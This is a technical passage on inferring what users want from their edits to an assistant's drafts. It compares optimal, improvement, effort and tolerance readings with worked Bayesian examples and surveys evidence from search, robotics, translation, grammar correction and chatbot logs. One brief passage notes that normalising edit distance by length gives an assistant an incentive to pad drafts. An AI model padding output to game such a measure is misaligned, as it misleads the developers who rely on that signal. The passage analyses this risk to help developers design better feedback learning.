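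They tested both methods with simulated experts on four problems. The scaled update needed the fewest corrections in planning paths and finding short round trips. On a version with several travellers, it did best when the expert could see a feature hidden from the learner, but worst when nothing was hidden. In the fourth problem, which used real relevance ratings for web pages, the original perceptron did best. The researchers suspect that a few very long early corrections changed the weights too much, and capping the expert's effort at between 5 and 15 operations removed most of the difference. A developer who gives more weight to long edits should probably cap that extra weight, although the experts in these tests were simple programs and none of the tasks involved editing text.

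None of these bounds limits how far the final output is from the best one. In the web-page test, the expert swapped two neighbouring pages only if the lower one was better by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. Suppose the learner lists five pages rated 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order. This is the worst possible order, but each page is only one point better than the one above it, so the expert changes nothing and the cost is zero.

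### Edit distance as a score for the original

All three models use X to infer the reward. A developer can instead use the correction only to score Y. If the user makes 30 edits to one draft and two to another, the assistant should produce more drafts like the second. This method doesn't teach the assistant to imitate X, so it doesn't matter that X is only good enough.

Misra and colleagues analyse a version with two stages. The learner first fits a function f that predicts the edit distance from the prompt and the draft, by minimising

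$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(\text{prompt}_i, Y_i) - d(Y_i, X_i)\big)^2$$

It then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy whose drafts have a low predicted cost, with a penalty of weight κ for moving away from the reference policy. The predicted cost may be far too low for drafts unlike any in the log, and the policy would then learn to write those drafts. Misra and colleagues therefore make the learner pessimistic. For each draft, it uses the highest cost predicted by any cost function that fits the log about as well as the best one.

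According to their theorem, this policy comes within ε of the target with high probability if the number of corrections is at least proportional to

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta) + \bar{C}^2\, D\, \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{F}|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and cost functions, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. D is the *Eluder dimension*, which measures how many drafts can have costs that earlier drafts don't determine. It is small if the cost depends linearly on a few features, such as length and formality.

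$\bar{C}^2$ measures how well the assistant's original drafts cover the drafts it should be writing:

$$\bar{C}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(Y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)}\right)^2\right]$$

If the target policy writes a short email 80% of the time and the assistant does so 30% of the time, $\bar{C}^2$ is about 2.2. If the assistant does so only 1% of the time, $\bar{C}^2$ is about 64, and the second term grows by a factor of 29. The learner has to see what users do with short drafts, and it can't get that information from a user who shortens long ones.

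The theorem requires the candidate sets to contain the target policy and the true cost function, but it doesn't require the balance equation that Misra and colleagues' result for DPO depends on, so edits can all go in one direction. But the pessimistic cost is impractical to compute in general, and Misra and colleagues didn't include this method in their experiments.

How well edit distance measures a draft's faults depends on why users stop editing. In the noiseless effort model, the user could have left Y alone, so X must be better than Y by at least p times the edit distance. In the local-search model, each edit adds at least g, so the improvement is at least g times the number of edits. In both models, a long correction therefore implies a large improvement. In the threshold model it doesn't, because the user will make 30 edits, if needed, to fix a draft that is only just unacceptable.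 None of the models sets an upper limit on the improvement, so a short correction can fix a very serious fault.

### One digit or a whole paragraph

Suppose one draft gives the meeting time as 3 pm when it is 4 pm, and the user changes one digit. Another draft has the right time, but the user finds a paragraph too stiff and replaces all 40 of its words. If the penalty for each error is the number of words changed, the wrong time gets 1 and the stiff paragraph gets 40, so the assistant learns to avoid stiff paragraphs far more strongly than wrong times. More data wouldn't help, because each wrong time would still have a penalty of 1.

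Misra and colleagues count each edit to a word or piece of a word equally, but their analysis allows any bounded measure of distance. A developer could give extra weight to numbers, names, dates and negations, so that correcting a wrong time counts as 50 edits. This would reverse the order of the two drafts, but the 50 would be the developer's guess about what the user cares about, which the developer was supposed to learn from the edits.

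Dividing the distance by the length of the draft, as Misra and colleagues do in their experiments, makes long and short drafts easier to compare. It also gives the assistant a reason to pad its drafts. Six edits to a 60-word email give a distance of 0.1, but if the assistant adds 60 harmless words that the user doesn't bother to delete, the same six edits give 0.05.

The effort model needs different weights because its distance should measure the user's work. With a weight of 50, the model would treat wrong times as very hard to fix, and so allow that a user might notice one and leave it. Keystrokes or seconds would be a better measure, and Goetschalckx and colleagues note that their framework extends easily to operations with different weights. But keystrokes can also mislead, since the user may have had to check a calendar before changing one digit.

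Accurate effort weights still wouldn't show how much the digit matters. If fixing it takes almost no work, the correction shows only that the user values the right time more than that small effort. Occasions when editing is harder would give better evidence. If a user typing on a phone stops fixing the tone but still fixes wrong times, the learner can infer that the time matters more.

### What unedited text shows

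When a user sends a draft unchanged, they may have approved it, tolerated its faults or not read it. The same is true of each sentence they leave unchanged when they edit a draft.

In the effort model, a user leaves a phrase unedited when no change to it is worth the work, so an unedited phrase is the strongest evidence where a change would have been easy. Suppose a draft ends with "Best regards", the only alternative is a casual sign-off, and β is 2. The learner starts with a 50% probability that the user prefers the casual sign-off by one point and a 50% probability that the user is indifferent. If changing the sign-off takes no effort and the user leaves it alone, the probability that the user prefers the casual one falls to 19%. If the effort penalty λd is 3, it falls only to 43%.

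It also falls to 43% if the change takes no effort but there is only an even chance that the user read the sign-off. So the learner can't tell from this phrase alone whether the user tolerated it or missed it. The user's other edits may help, since someone who changed the last line of an email probably read at least some of what came before it.

We can conclude even less under the threshold model. An unedited draft is good enough as a whole, but the user may still dislike any particular sentence in it. In an edited draft, the user may have disliked two sentences equally, fixed one, and stopped because the draft was now acceptable. A learner that treats the other sentence as approved will repeat it.

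Whichever of these explanations is true, SFT treats an unedited draft as a target, while DPO and the preference perceptron learn nothing from it. Losey and colleagues' robot also doesn't change its estimate while nobody pushes it, although in their full model, not being pushed is evidence that the current path is acceptable.

The cost-based method gives an unedited draft the best score, zero. This is reasonable if the user read the draft and sent it. But a user may find a draft so bad that they close it and write the email themselves in another program. Unless the log records what happened to the draft, the learner gives the abandoned draft the same score.

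## How much do the readings differ, and can data tell them apart?

Suppose an assistant can write an email in 10, 7, 4 or 1 sentences, with neighbouring lengths one step apart. It drafts 10 sentences (Y), and the user cuts them to 7 (X). The learner assumes that the user has an ideal length and that the reward is minus the number of steps from it. For a user whose ideal is 4, the four lengths score −2, −1, 0 and −1. The learner starts with the four ideals equally likely, and β is 2.

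### One correction, four beliefs

On the optimal reading, the user chose 7 sentences from all four lengths. If the ideal is 7, the probability of that choice is

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{-2}+e^{0}+e^{-2}+e^{-4}} = \frac{1}{1.289} = 0.776$$

The denominator has one term each for 10, 7, 4 and 1 sentences. If the ideal is 4 sentences, the numerator becomes $e^{-2}$ and the probability falls to 0.105.

On the improvement reading, the learner compares only 7 with 10. For every ideal except 10, the shorter email is one step closer, so the probability is σ(2), or 0.881. If the ideal is 10, the probability is σ(−2), or 0.119.

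For the nearest-fix reading, take the effort model with a penalty λ of 2 per step. If the ideal is 7, the probability is

$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{-2}+e^{-6}+e^{-10}} = 0.495$$

Because λ equals β here, the benefit of a step towards the ideal equals its penalty. A user whose ideal is 1 sentence is therefore equally likely to stop at any of the four lengths.

In the threshold model, another version of the nearest-fix reading, the user makes the smallest change that brings the email within one step of the ideal. A user whose ideal is 10 or 7 would leave the draft alone, and one whose ideal is 1 would cut it to 4. Only a user whose ideal is 4 would cut it to 7.

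These are the probabilities that the user turns 10 sentences into 7:

| Ideal length | Optimal | Improvement | Effort | One-step tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.881 | 0.331 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.881 | 0.250 | 0 |

The ideals started out equally likely, so dividing each column by its total gives the learner's new belief. The last column below shows which draft has the smallest expected distance from the ideal.

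| Reading | Ideal 10 | Ideal 7 | Ideal 4 | Ideal 1 | Best next draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.115 | 0.765 | 0.104 | 0.016 | 7 |
| Improvement | 0.043 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 4 |
| Effort | 0.016 | 0.453 | 0.303 | 0.228 | 4 |
| One-step tolerance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

In the effort model, 7 sentences is the most probable ideal length but not the best length for a draft. A 4-sentence draft is on average 2 × 0.016 + 0.453 + 0.228 = 0.71 steps from the ideal, while a 7-sentence draft is 0.78 steps from it, because more than half of the probability is on lengths shorter than 7.

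Using the wrong reading can be worse than making no inference. If the user has an ideal of 4 and a one-step tolerance, a learner that uses the optimal reading lowers its belief in the truth from 25% to 10%. In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) also found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can leave a robot worse off than keeping its prior belief.

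The learner is certain in the last row only because it knows the tolerance. Suppose instead that tolerances of 0, 1 and 2 steps are equally likely. A user with no tolerance stops at 7 only if the ideal is 7, one with a one-step tolerance only if it is 4, and one with a two-step tolerance only if it is 1. The learner then gives 7, 4 and 1 a probability of one third each. This is almost the same belief as under the improvement reading, although it comes from a much more detailed model of the user.

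The best next draft also depends heavily on the prior. If the learner had ruled out one-sentence emails from the start, the best next draft would be 7 on the improvement reading and in the effort model. Only the one-step tolerance would still lead to 4. On the improvement reading, the correction gives no reason to prefer 4 to 7. The learner chose 4 because it is in the middle of the three ideals that remained likely.

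Whatever the prior, the correction multiplies the odds of an ideal of 7 over an ideal of 4 by a likelihood ratio of 7.4 on the optimal reading, 1 on the improvement reading, 1.5 in the effort model and 0 with a one-step tolerance. On the optimal reading, a learner that initially considered 4 ten times as likely as 7 would still slightly favour 4 after the correction.

### Changing the draft

If the assistant always starts with 10 sentences, more corrections may never separate the optimal reading from the effort model. With Y fixed, the effort penalty depends only on X, so the learner can absorb it into the reward:

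$$r'(X) = r(X) - \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, d(Y, X)$$

A user with reward r′ who ignores effort makes the same choices as a user with reward r who minds it. In the example, someone who wants one sentence but dislikes editing behaves just like someone who doesn't care about length. The learner can rule out the second explanation only because it assumes that every user has an ideal and loses one point per step.

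Changing the draft Y distinguishes the two readings. If X is optimal, its distribution shouldn't depend on the draft, whereas a nearest fix should stay close to it. If a user's ideal email has 7 sentences, the corrected emails on the optimal reading average 6.9 sentences whether the drafts have 10 sentences or 1. In the effort model, they average 8.5 sentences after the long drafts and 4.0 after the short ones.

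The learner doesn't need to know the ideal to run this test. Suppose that, after the user has cut 10 sentences to 7, the assistant drafts a similar email in one sentence. Each reading has already produced a belief about the ideal, which gives a prediction for what the user does next:

| Reading | Leaves it at 1 | Extends it to 4 | Extends it to 7 | Extends it to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 4% | 16% | 62% | 18% |
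| Effort | 53% | 31% | 16% | 1% |
| One-step tolerance | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tolerance of 0, 1 or 2 steps | 67% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The improvement reading has no row because it can only predict the result of a comparison between two given texts, not which better text a user will write.

In practice the two emails will differ in more than the length of the draft, so a developer would need to assign short and long drafts at random, over many emails, and compare the averages. Even then, a difference could have several explanations. A long draft may remind the user of something worth saying, so that the ideal email is longer, or the user may think of 7 sentences as short after reading 10. A strong dependence on Y counts against the optimal reading, but it doesn't prove that the user was saving effort.

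To test for effort specifically, a developer can make editing easier or harder. Suppose the ideal response has 4 sentences and the draft has 10. In the effort model, lowering λ from 2 to 1 raises the share of users who cut the draft to 4 from 33% to 64%. On the optimal reading and in the threshold model, easier editing has no effect on the corrections.

Another option is to show the user the 7-sentence email beside a 4-sentence one and ask which is better, so that no editing is involved. After the original correction, the user should pick the 7-sentence email 79% of the time on the optimal reading, 40% on the improvement reading and 48% in the effort model. A user with a one-step tolerance should pick the 4-sentence email, if they choose the better one when both are acceptable. This comparison tests the optimal reading well but hardly separates improvement from effort.

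An experimenter who knows the reward can check the optimal reading directly. *Q-OIL* (2026) did this for people who took over from a learning agent, and found that their actions were worse than both the best available actions and those in human demonstrations. For text, an experimenter could give users a brief that fixes the ideal, such as "four sentences, formal", and measure how close their edits come to it. However, someone following a brief may edit more or less thoroughly than someone about to send their own email.

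### Silence after the assistant adopts X

Suppose the assistant switches to 7-sentence emails and the user stops correcting them. The user's ideal could be 7 sentences, or it could be 4 with a one-step tolerance, since users may leave a draft unedited when it is merely acceptable. The learner can't tell these two cases apart, however many 7-sentence emails the user accepts.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build a similar tolerance into a model of when people take over from a robot. The probability of stepping in is

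$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi(\text{gain} - c)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 much as σ does. The gain is the value of what the person would do minus the average value of what they expect the robot to do. The threshold c is higher when intervening takes more effort. With a gain of 1 and c at 0, the person steps in 84% of the time, and the same is true with a gain of 3 and c at 2. The rate of intervention therefore can't show whether the person is fussy about small faults or putting up with larger ones.

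In simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand so that the simulated people intervened less than 30% of the time. Their method matched or beat five others on four tasks after a small number of interventions, but the simulated people followed the same intervention model the method assumed.

A developer could learn more by having the assistant occasionally draft at a different length. If it drafts 4 sentences and the user expands the draft back to 7, then the user is not someone whose ideal is 4 and who tolerates drafts one step away from it. If the user leaves the 4 sentences alone, the learner should doubt that 7 is the only length the user wants. The drawback is that some users will get worse drafts.

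The timing of a correction may also help. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* describes earlier work by Spencer and others that treats the point where a person steps in as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. A user who stops an assistant halfway through a long answer gives similar evidence about how much length they will tolerate, but a log of Y and X would not include the timing. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, the robot's behaviour before an intervention predicted corrections well, while comparing the corrected motion with the one it replaced was better for inferring the person's goal.

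### A belief over readings

A learner that can't tell which reading is right can keep a belief over readings as well as rewards. With $m$ standing for the reading, Bayes' rule becomes

$$P(r, m \mid X, Y) \propto P(X \mid r, m, Y)\, P(r)\, P(m)$$

if the reading and the reward are independent beforehand. To predict what the user wants, the learner averages over the readings, giving more weight to those that have explained past corrections better.

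Suppose the learner gives the optimal reading and the one-step tolerance a probability of 50% each. Averaged over the four ideals, a correction from 10 sentences to 7 has probability 0.253 under the optimal reading and 0.250 under the tolerance, so both readings stay at about 50% afterward. The learner then gives 55% to an ideal of 4 sentences and 39% to an ideal of 7, so its best next draft has 4 sentences.

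The next correction can show whether the user has the one-step tolerance. If the assistant drafts one sentence and the user leaves it alone, the probability of that tolerance rises to 97%. If the user extends the draft to 7 sentences, the tolerance is ruled out, because no user with it would have made both corrections. Including the effort model in the comparison would make the result less clear, since that model gives the user a 53% chance of leaving the one-sentence draft alone.

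Ruling out a reading after one surprising edit is risky when the model has no noise. Under such a model, a user with a one-step tolerance can never cut 10 sentences to 1, but a real user with that tolerance might do so by accident. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should fall back on a safe default when it observes a choice that is impossible under its model. A learner with several readings can instead shift its belief to the others, if at least one of them allows the edit.

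The improvement reading needs an extra assumption before it can enter such a mixture, because the learner needs the probability of X, not only whether X beats Y. For example, the learner could assume that the user picks at random from the drafts that are better than Y. If the ideal is 7, only draft 7 is better, so the user certainly picks it. If the ideal is 4 or 1, three drafts are better, so the user picks 7 with probability one third. The learner's belief becomes 60% for an ideal of 7 and 20% each for 4 and 1. Its best next draft is then 7, although the two-option comparison led to 4. Adding this assumption to compare the readings therefore also changes what the learner concludes about the user.

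People may also correct in different ways on different occasions. A user might rewrite an email to a client until it is as good as they can make it, and only patch one to a colleague. In that case, the choice between rewriting and patching is itself evidence about what matters to the user. Jeon and colleagues provide a template for this in their model of *meta-choice*, in which a person first chooses a kind of feedback and then a particular act of that kind:

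$$P(c^* \mid r) = \sum_i P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)\, P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the choice set for one kind of feedback. The first choice is also Boltzmann, with its own rationality parameter β₀, and it favours the kind of feedback that leads to the highest expected reward.

Jeon and colleagues tested the model on a simulated robot that a person could either correct or switch off. When every possible correction led through lava, a learner that took account of the available corrections inferred more strongly from the switch-off that lava was bad. Assuming a deliberate choice did harm when the simulated person chose between the two kinds of feedback at random. By the same reasoning, a learner shouldn't infer from a user's patch that an email was unimportant, unless there is evidence that the user saves careful rewriting for important ones.

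### The scale of the reward

Corrections depend only on the product of β and the reward, so even unlimited corrections leave the scale of the reward unknown. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) notes that in games, a highly rational player with little at stake behaves just like an erratic player with a lot at stake. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites a result by Skalse and others that if β is known and the same for every choice, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of each outcome up to an additive constant.

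An unknown scale is often harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change which email is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner using the Boltzmann model can have the wrong β and still rank policies correctly. It also proves that this guarantee doesn't extend to any other error in the model. The theorem is about sequential decisions, so it applies to text only by analogy, but it suggests that a developer with plenty of corrections should worry more about choosing the wrong reading than about getting β wrong.

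When there are few corrections, the β that the learner assumes also matters. On the optimal reading, after the cut from 10 sentences to 7, the learner gives an ideal of 7 a probability of 51% if it assumes a β of 1, 77% at 2 and 96% at 4. Its probability for an ideal of 4 falls from 19% to 10% to 2%. If the ideal is actually 4, the learner that assumes the highest β will need the most evidence to recover. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it, and recommends erring on the low side.

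They also estimated β by assigning people a reward and asking them to give feedback according to it. They used four rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each. A developer could do the same with written briefs for emails and vary the length of the drafts to learn about effort and tolerance as well as noise.

In the effort model, reward can be measured in edits. Rescaling the reward and adjusting β to match leaves λ unchanged, so corrections to varied drafts can show how many edits a user will make to bring an email one step closer to the ideal. But a user who makes more edits may just mind editing less, so corrections can't show whether one user cares more about length than another.

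The harder case is a β that varies from one comparison to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this as limited attention. The log-odds of preferring one answer to another are

$$\eta + \beta\,[\,r(X) - r(Y)\,]$$

where β is now high if the difference is easy to notice, and η is a default tendency, such as picking whichever answer comes first. If people choose two answers equally often, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults, and that more data or a prior over rewards doesn't remove the problem.

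This can reverse a ranking. Suppose emails A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B and A to C by the same small log-odds ε, because A's advantage is a correct detail that is hard to check. They prefer B to C by 5ε, because C has an obviously rude greeting. The majority is right about every pair, but no set of rewards fits all three log-odds exactly, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward of 3.33ε and A only 2.67ε.

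Data other than the choices themselves, such as response time, can help. Xing analysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was. Response time carried a little more, because people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The task tested eyesight rather than taste, so this is only weak evidence that the time a user spends on an edit would show how much the edit mattered.

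### Learning from a sequence of corrections

Suppose the assistant adopts 7 sentences and the user now cuts the next email to 4. The learner treats the two corrections as independent given the ideal, and multiplies their likelihoods:

| Reading | Ideal 10 | Ideal 7 | Ideal 4 | Ideal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.011 | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.011 |
| Improvement | 0.009 | 0.063 | 0.464 | 0.464 |
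| Effort | 0.001 | 0.034 | 0.639 | 0.326 |

On the optimal reading, the user named two different ideals, so one of the corrections must be noise. In the effort model, the user was moving towards a short email in stages. None of the fixed tolerances is consistent with both corrections, because a user with a constant ideal and tolerance would have accepted 7 sentences. The sequence is about 1.5 times as probable in the effort model as on the optimal reading, so it is weak evidence about which reading is right. It is better evidence about the user's ideal, because the learner now has good reason to avoid 10 sentences on every reading and 7 on two of them.

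Multiplying likelihoods can lead to badly wrong conclusions when the corrections are parts of one plan. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries to the wrong place. A person can push only one arm at a time, so to redirect the bag they have to push one arm towards the right place, which squeezes or stretches the bag, and then push the other arm to restore its shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation concludes that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape.

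Li and colleagues instead give the whole sequence of K corrections a score:

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{K} a^{K-t}\, r(\xi_t) - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{K} \|u_t\|^2$$

Here $\xi_t$ is the trajectory after correction t, and $u_t$ is the force the person applied. The factor $a$ reduces the weight of earlier trajectories, and λ sets the penalty for effort. The probability of a sequence is proportional to $e^D$. Normalising it requires accounting for the other corrections the person could have made. Li and colleagues approximate these by the best possible sequence of K corrections for each candidate reward. A reward therefore becomes more probable if, under that reward, the person's pushes achieved nearly as much as the best K pushes could have.

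They compared this method with two others that use the same trade-off between reward and effort. One treats each correction as independent, and the other considers only the initial and final trajectories. Nine people each corrected the arms in five episodes, and the robot had to pick the right reward out of three:

| What the robot learns from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence | 82% |
| Each correction independently | 31% |
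| The initial and final trajectories | 53% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time, so treating the corrections as independent was no better than chance. Although the study was small and results varied widely between people, it is good evidence that the order of corrections contains useful information. As in Losey and colleagues' study, though, the researchers had told participants what to aim for and asked them to minimise their effort.

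The same can happen with text. Suppose a user deletes a paragraph that contains the meeting time, then adds the time to the first sentence. The deletion alone suggests that the time didn't matter. A log that stores only Y and X avoids this mistake, but it is like the robot that used only the initial and final trajectories. That robot did worse partly because people could never get both arms right throughout. In an easier online task with one robot and 15 participants, people could correct the path almost perfectly, and using only the initial and final trajectories worked about as well as using the whole sequence. A user can usually fix every part of an email before sending it, so the intermediate versions may add little unless the user gives up early.

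The score would also need to change for edits within one email. Li and colleagues reward the intermediate trajectories because the robot moves through them, and a person won't make it crush the groceries now to avoid a push later. But nobody receives a half-edited email, so a user can briefly delete the meeting time without harm. The intermediate terms make more sense for a series of separate emails that the user sends.

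## Which reading fits how people correct?

Evidence about how people correct comes from studies of web search, robotics, translation, grammar correction and logs of chatbot use. Most of these studies were designed for other purposes, and none directly compares all three readings.

### Rankings rebuilt from clicks

The improvement reading implies that X is better than Y, which an outside judge can check. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked it with data from a study in which 16 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions each. Y was the first list of results for a question. No student wrote an X, so the researchers built one by moving every result the student had clicked while working on the question, including results from later searches, to the top of the first list.

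Five assessors ranked the results for relevance, and the researchers scored each list with a standard measure that gives more weight to results near the top. The rebuilt list (X) scored higher than the original (Y) on about 60% of queries and lower on about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the student had clicked nothing or only the top result, so X and Y were identical. When their scores differed, X was better about six times out of seven.

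A third of the students had received Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third had received them with the top two swapped. Their clicks still produced better lists, which suggests that people can correct bad output as well as good output, though the reversed lists are a weak test of this. If Google's order was right, a reversed list has the worst result at the top, and moving any other result there improves it. A student who clicked one result at random would improve a reversed list 90% of the time and make a correctly ordered list worse just as often, so the unaltered lists are better evidence of judgement.

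The study supports the improvement reading for clicks. It can't test the optimal reading, because the students weren't trying to produce the best ranking. It can't test the nearest-fix reading either, because the researchers' rule kept the unclicked results in their original order, whatever the students thought of them.

### Corrections to a robot arm

Wang and Fitzgerald's *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Each correction gave the researchers two paths from the point where the person stepped in, the one the robot had planned and the one the person provided. They turned these into preferences in two ways. For whole-path pairs, they assumed only that the corrected path was better on average than the planned one. For step-by-step pairs, they divided both paths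 into 30 points and assumed that each corrected point was better than the planned point at the same stage.

They then tested how well the learned values identified the person's goal on a grid of locations one centimetre apart. The scores below are KL divergences, which measure how far the inferred probabilities are from a target centred on the true goal, with zero being a perfect match.

| Pairs | Linear values | Nonlinear values (a small neural network) |
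|---|---|---|
| Whole path | 1.704 | 0.703 |
| Step by step | 1.574 | 0.073 |

The nonlinear models did about as well on people whose corrections they hadn't seen in training.

The comparisons worked without the assumption that any correction was optimal, but this doesn't show that the corrections were suboptimal. A perfect correction is also better than what it replaces, so the same method would work if everyone had corrected perfectly.

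The best result also depends on a stronger assumption than the improvement reading makes, namely that each point on the corrected path is better than the planned one. Someone who backs the arm away from an obstacle may move it through worse points than the planned ones, even if the whole path is better. The whole-path pairs match the improvement reading, and their score was almost ten times as high as the best result's.

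Wang and Fitzgerald also trained the values to make the inferred goals match the true ones, so the low score is good evidence that corrections contain enough information to locate a goal, but weaker evidence that people choose the way the comparison model assumes. Of the models they tested, a version of MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's intervention model, was closest to the optimal reading. It treats each step of a correction as a Boltzmann choice among possible next steps. It did significantly worse than the best model, which combined step-by-step pairs with evidence from before the intervention. The two models also handle the timing of interventions differently, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the choice of reading.

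### Translations that stay near the draft

Translation offers a better test of the optimal reading, under which X shouldn't depend on Y. In *post-editing*, a translator corrects a machine's draft, and researchers can compare the result with a translation written from scratch.

In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) made this comparison on three datasets. One measure was lexical variety, the number of different words in a text divided by its total word count. Machine translation scores low on it, probably because it favours the most common translation of each word. The table shows how far raw and post-edited machine translations fell below translations from scratch.

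| Translation | Raw machine output | After post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| German to English, news | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| English to German, news | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Spanish to German, news | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English to German, subtitles | 10.9% | 3.9% |
| English to French, subtitles | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Chinese to English, news | 7.0% | 4.8% |

Post-editing brought the text closer to a fresh translation in every row, but some difference always remained, although for Spanish to German it wasn't statistically significant. Toral attributes the remaining difference to the draft priming the translator.

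Each dataset has a flaw that could affect these figures. Volunteers wrote the fresh translations of the subtitles, and they may not have been professionals. The first three rows use news articles originally in Czech, and the fresh translations came from the Czech. In the Chinese data, the raw output and the drafts for editing came from different systems.

Comparing edited drafts with each other avoids most of these problems. For the English-to-German subtitles, drafts from neural systems were 12.2% less varied than fresh translations, and drafts from older statistical systems were 9.6% less varied. After editing, these figures fell to 4.2% and 3.5%. For English to French, they fell from 8.2% and 4.6% to 1.9% and 0.7%. Between a quarter and a third of the difference between the drafts remained after editing. The news data showed the same pattern for statistical and rule-based systems. Since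 the task stays the same and only the draft changes, this result counts against the optimal reading.

The effect may be too small to notice in a single text. Toral describes a 2017 study by Daems and others in which translation students and their colleagues tried to tell post-edited news from fresh translations. Neither they nor a classifier with 55 features could do so reliably.

Staying near the draft needn't make a translation worse. According to Toral's review, most studies find that post-edited translations have about as few errors as fresh ones, or fewer. Readers' preferences varied. In one study of a software manual, they chose the fresh translation 63% of the time, while in another, Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada preferred post-edited library information by 49% to 42%. If several translations are equally good, a translator with even a slight preference for less effort will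 pick the one nearest the draft. The evidence therefore supports including effort in the model, but it doesn't show that X is worse than the best output.

Instructions also affect how people correct. For the news data from European languages, the researchers asked translators to make only the changes needed for acceptable quality, which is almost a definition of the threshold model. The subtitle data also came from light post-editing. Only the Chinese-to-English translators did full post-editing, and their translations still had less variety than those written from scratch.

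Many drafts receive no edits. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), raters changed only 37 of 150 machine-translated segments from German to English, and the researchers say the raters considered the rest good enough. *DivEMT* (2022), which covers six target languages, describes machine translations that received no edits as "error-less". The first description fits the threshold model and the second fits the optimal reading, but the behaviour is the same in both studies.

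DivEMT also reports the *human-targeted translation edit rate*, roughly the number of edits per word needed to turn a draft into its post-edited version. For one system, Ukrainian drafts had by far the highest rate, and Dutch and Italian had the lowest. Every reading predicts more editing when drafts are worse, so the rate alone can't show which reading is right.

### Grammatical but still awkward

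Research on grammar correction distinguishes *minimal edits*, which fix an error and change nothing else, from *fluency edits*, which rewrite a phrase to make it sound natural. If a learner of English writes that people "are drag to buy" a product, a minimal edit gives "are dragged to buy" and a fluency edit gives "are compelled to buy".

In *JFLEG*, Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) collected four corrections from crowd workers for each of 1,511 sentences by English learners. They wanted fluency edits because Sakaguchi and others had argued that minimal edits often leave a sentence sounding unnatural. They asked workers to make each sentence sound natural to a native speaker, but also to keep as much of the original as possible.

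The researchers examined 100 of the corrections and found that 69% contained a minimal edit and 25% a fluency edit, with some containing both. After correction, 23% of the sentences were still awkward. Workers had made fluency edits to only 38% of the sentences that were originally awkward.

Of all the evidence on text, this comes closest to a direct test of the optimal reading, because the researchers set the goal and could check whether each X met it. Many of the Xs didn't sound natural. However, the instructions also asked workers to preserve the original, so a worker who left an awkward phrase alone may have been following that request. X could then be the best output by the two goals combined. For these workers, the request had much the same effect as an effort penalty, so the data can't show how much of the text they would have changed without it.

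The improvement reading also fits the same data well. Two of the researchers ranked six versions of each of 150 sentences: the original, one human correction and the output of four automatic systems. On a scale derived from those rankings, the originals scored −1.64, the systems between −0.51 and 0.21, and the human corrections 2.60. The human corrections were much better than the originals on average, though many could have been improved further.

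The corrections also stayed near the original. On average, a correction was 13 characters away from its original, while two people's corrections of the same sentence were 15 characters apart. If everyone had aimed at a single ideal sentence, their corrections should have been closer to one another. People seem instead to have made small, partly different changes to the original, which fits the nearest-fix reading. But the distance between corrections also reflects the large number of valid corrections a sentence can have, which Choshen and Abend measured in similar data.

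People may edit lightly even when nobody asks them to. Napoles and colleagues compare their data with corrections from Lang-8, a website where users correct one another's writing and aren't limited to minimal edits. Those users changed 35% of sentences, and the average edit distance was four characters. But many of the unchanged sentences may have needed no correction, and Napoles and colleagues consider the Lang-8 corrections less reliable than their own.

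### How chatbot users correct

Few chatbot users seem to write out the answer they wanted. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 223 conversations by hand and found 101 pieces of feedback:

| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Pointed out an error, with information about it or how to fix it | 18 |
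| Pointed out an error and added nothing | 13 |
| Gave praise or confirmation | 9 |

Only the 18 cases in the third row could contain a stated replacement, and some of them probably don't. Someone who writes "That's the wrong day, it clashes with the board meeting" explains the error without giving the right day. Stated replacements therefore made up at most 18% of the feedback and appeared in at most 8% of the conversations.

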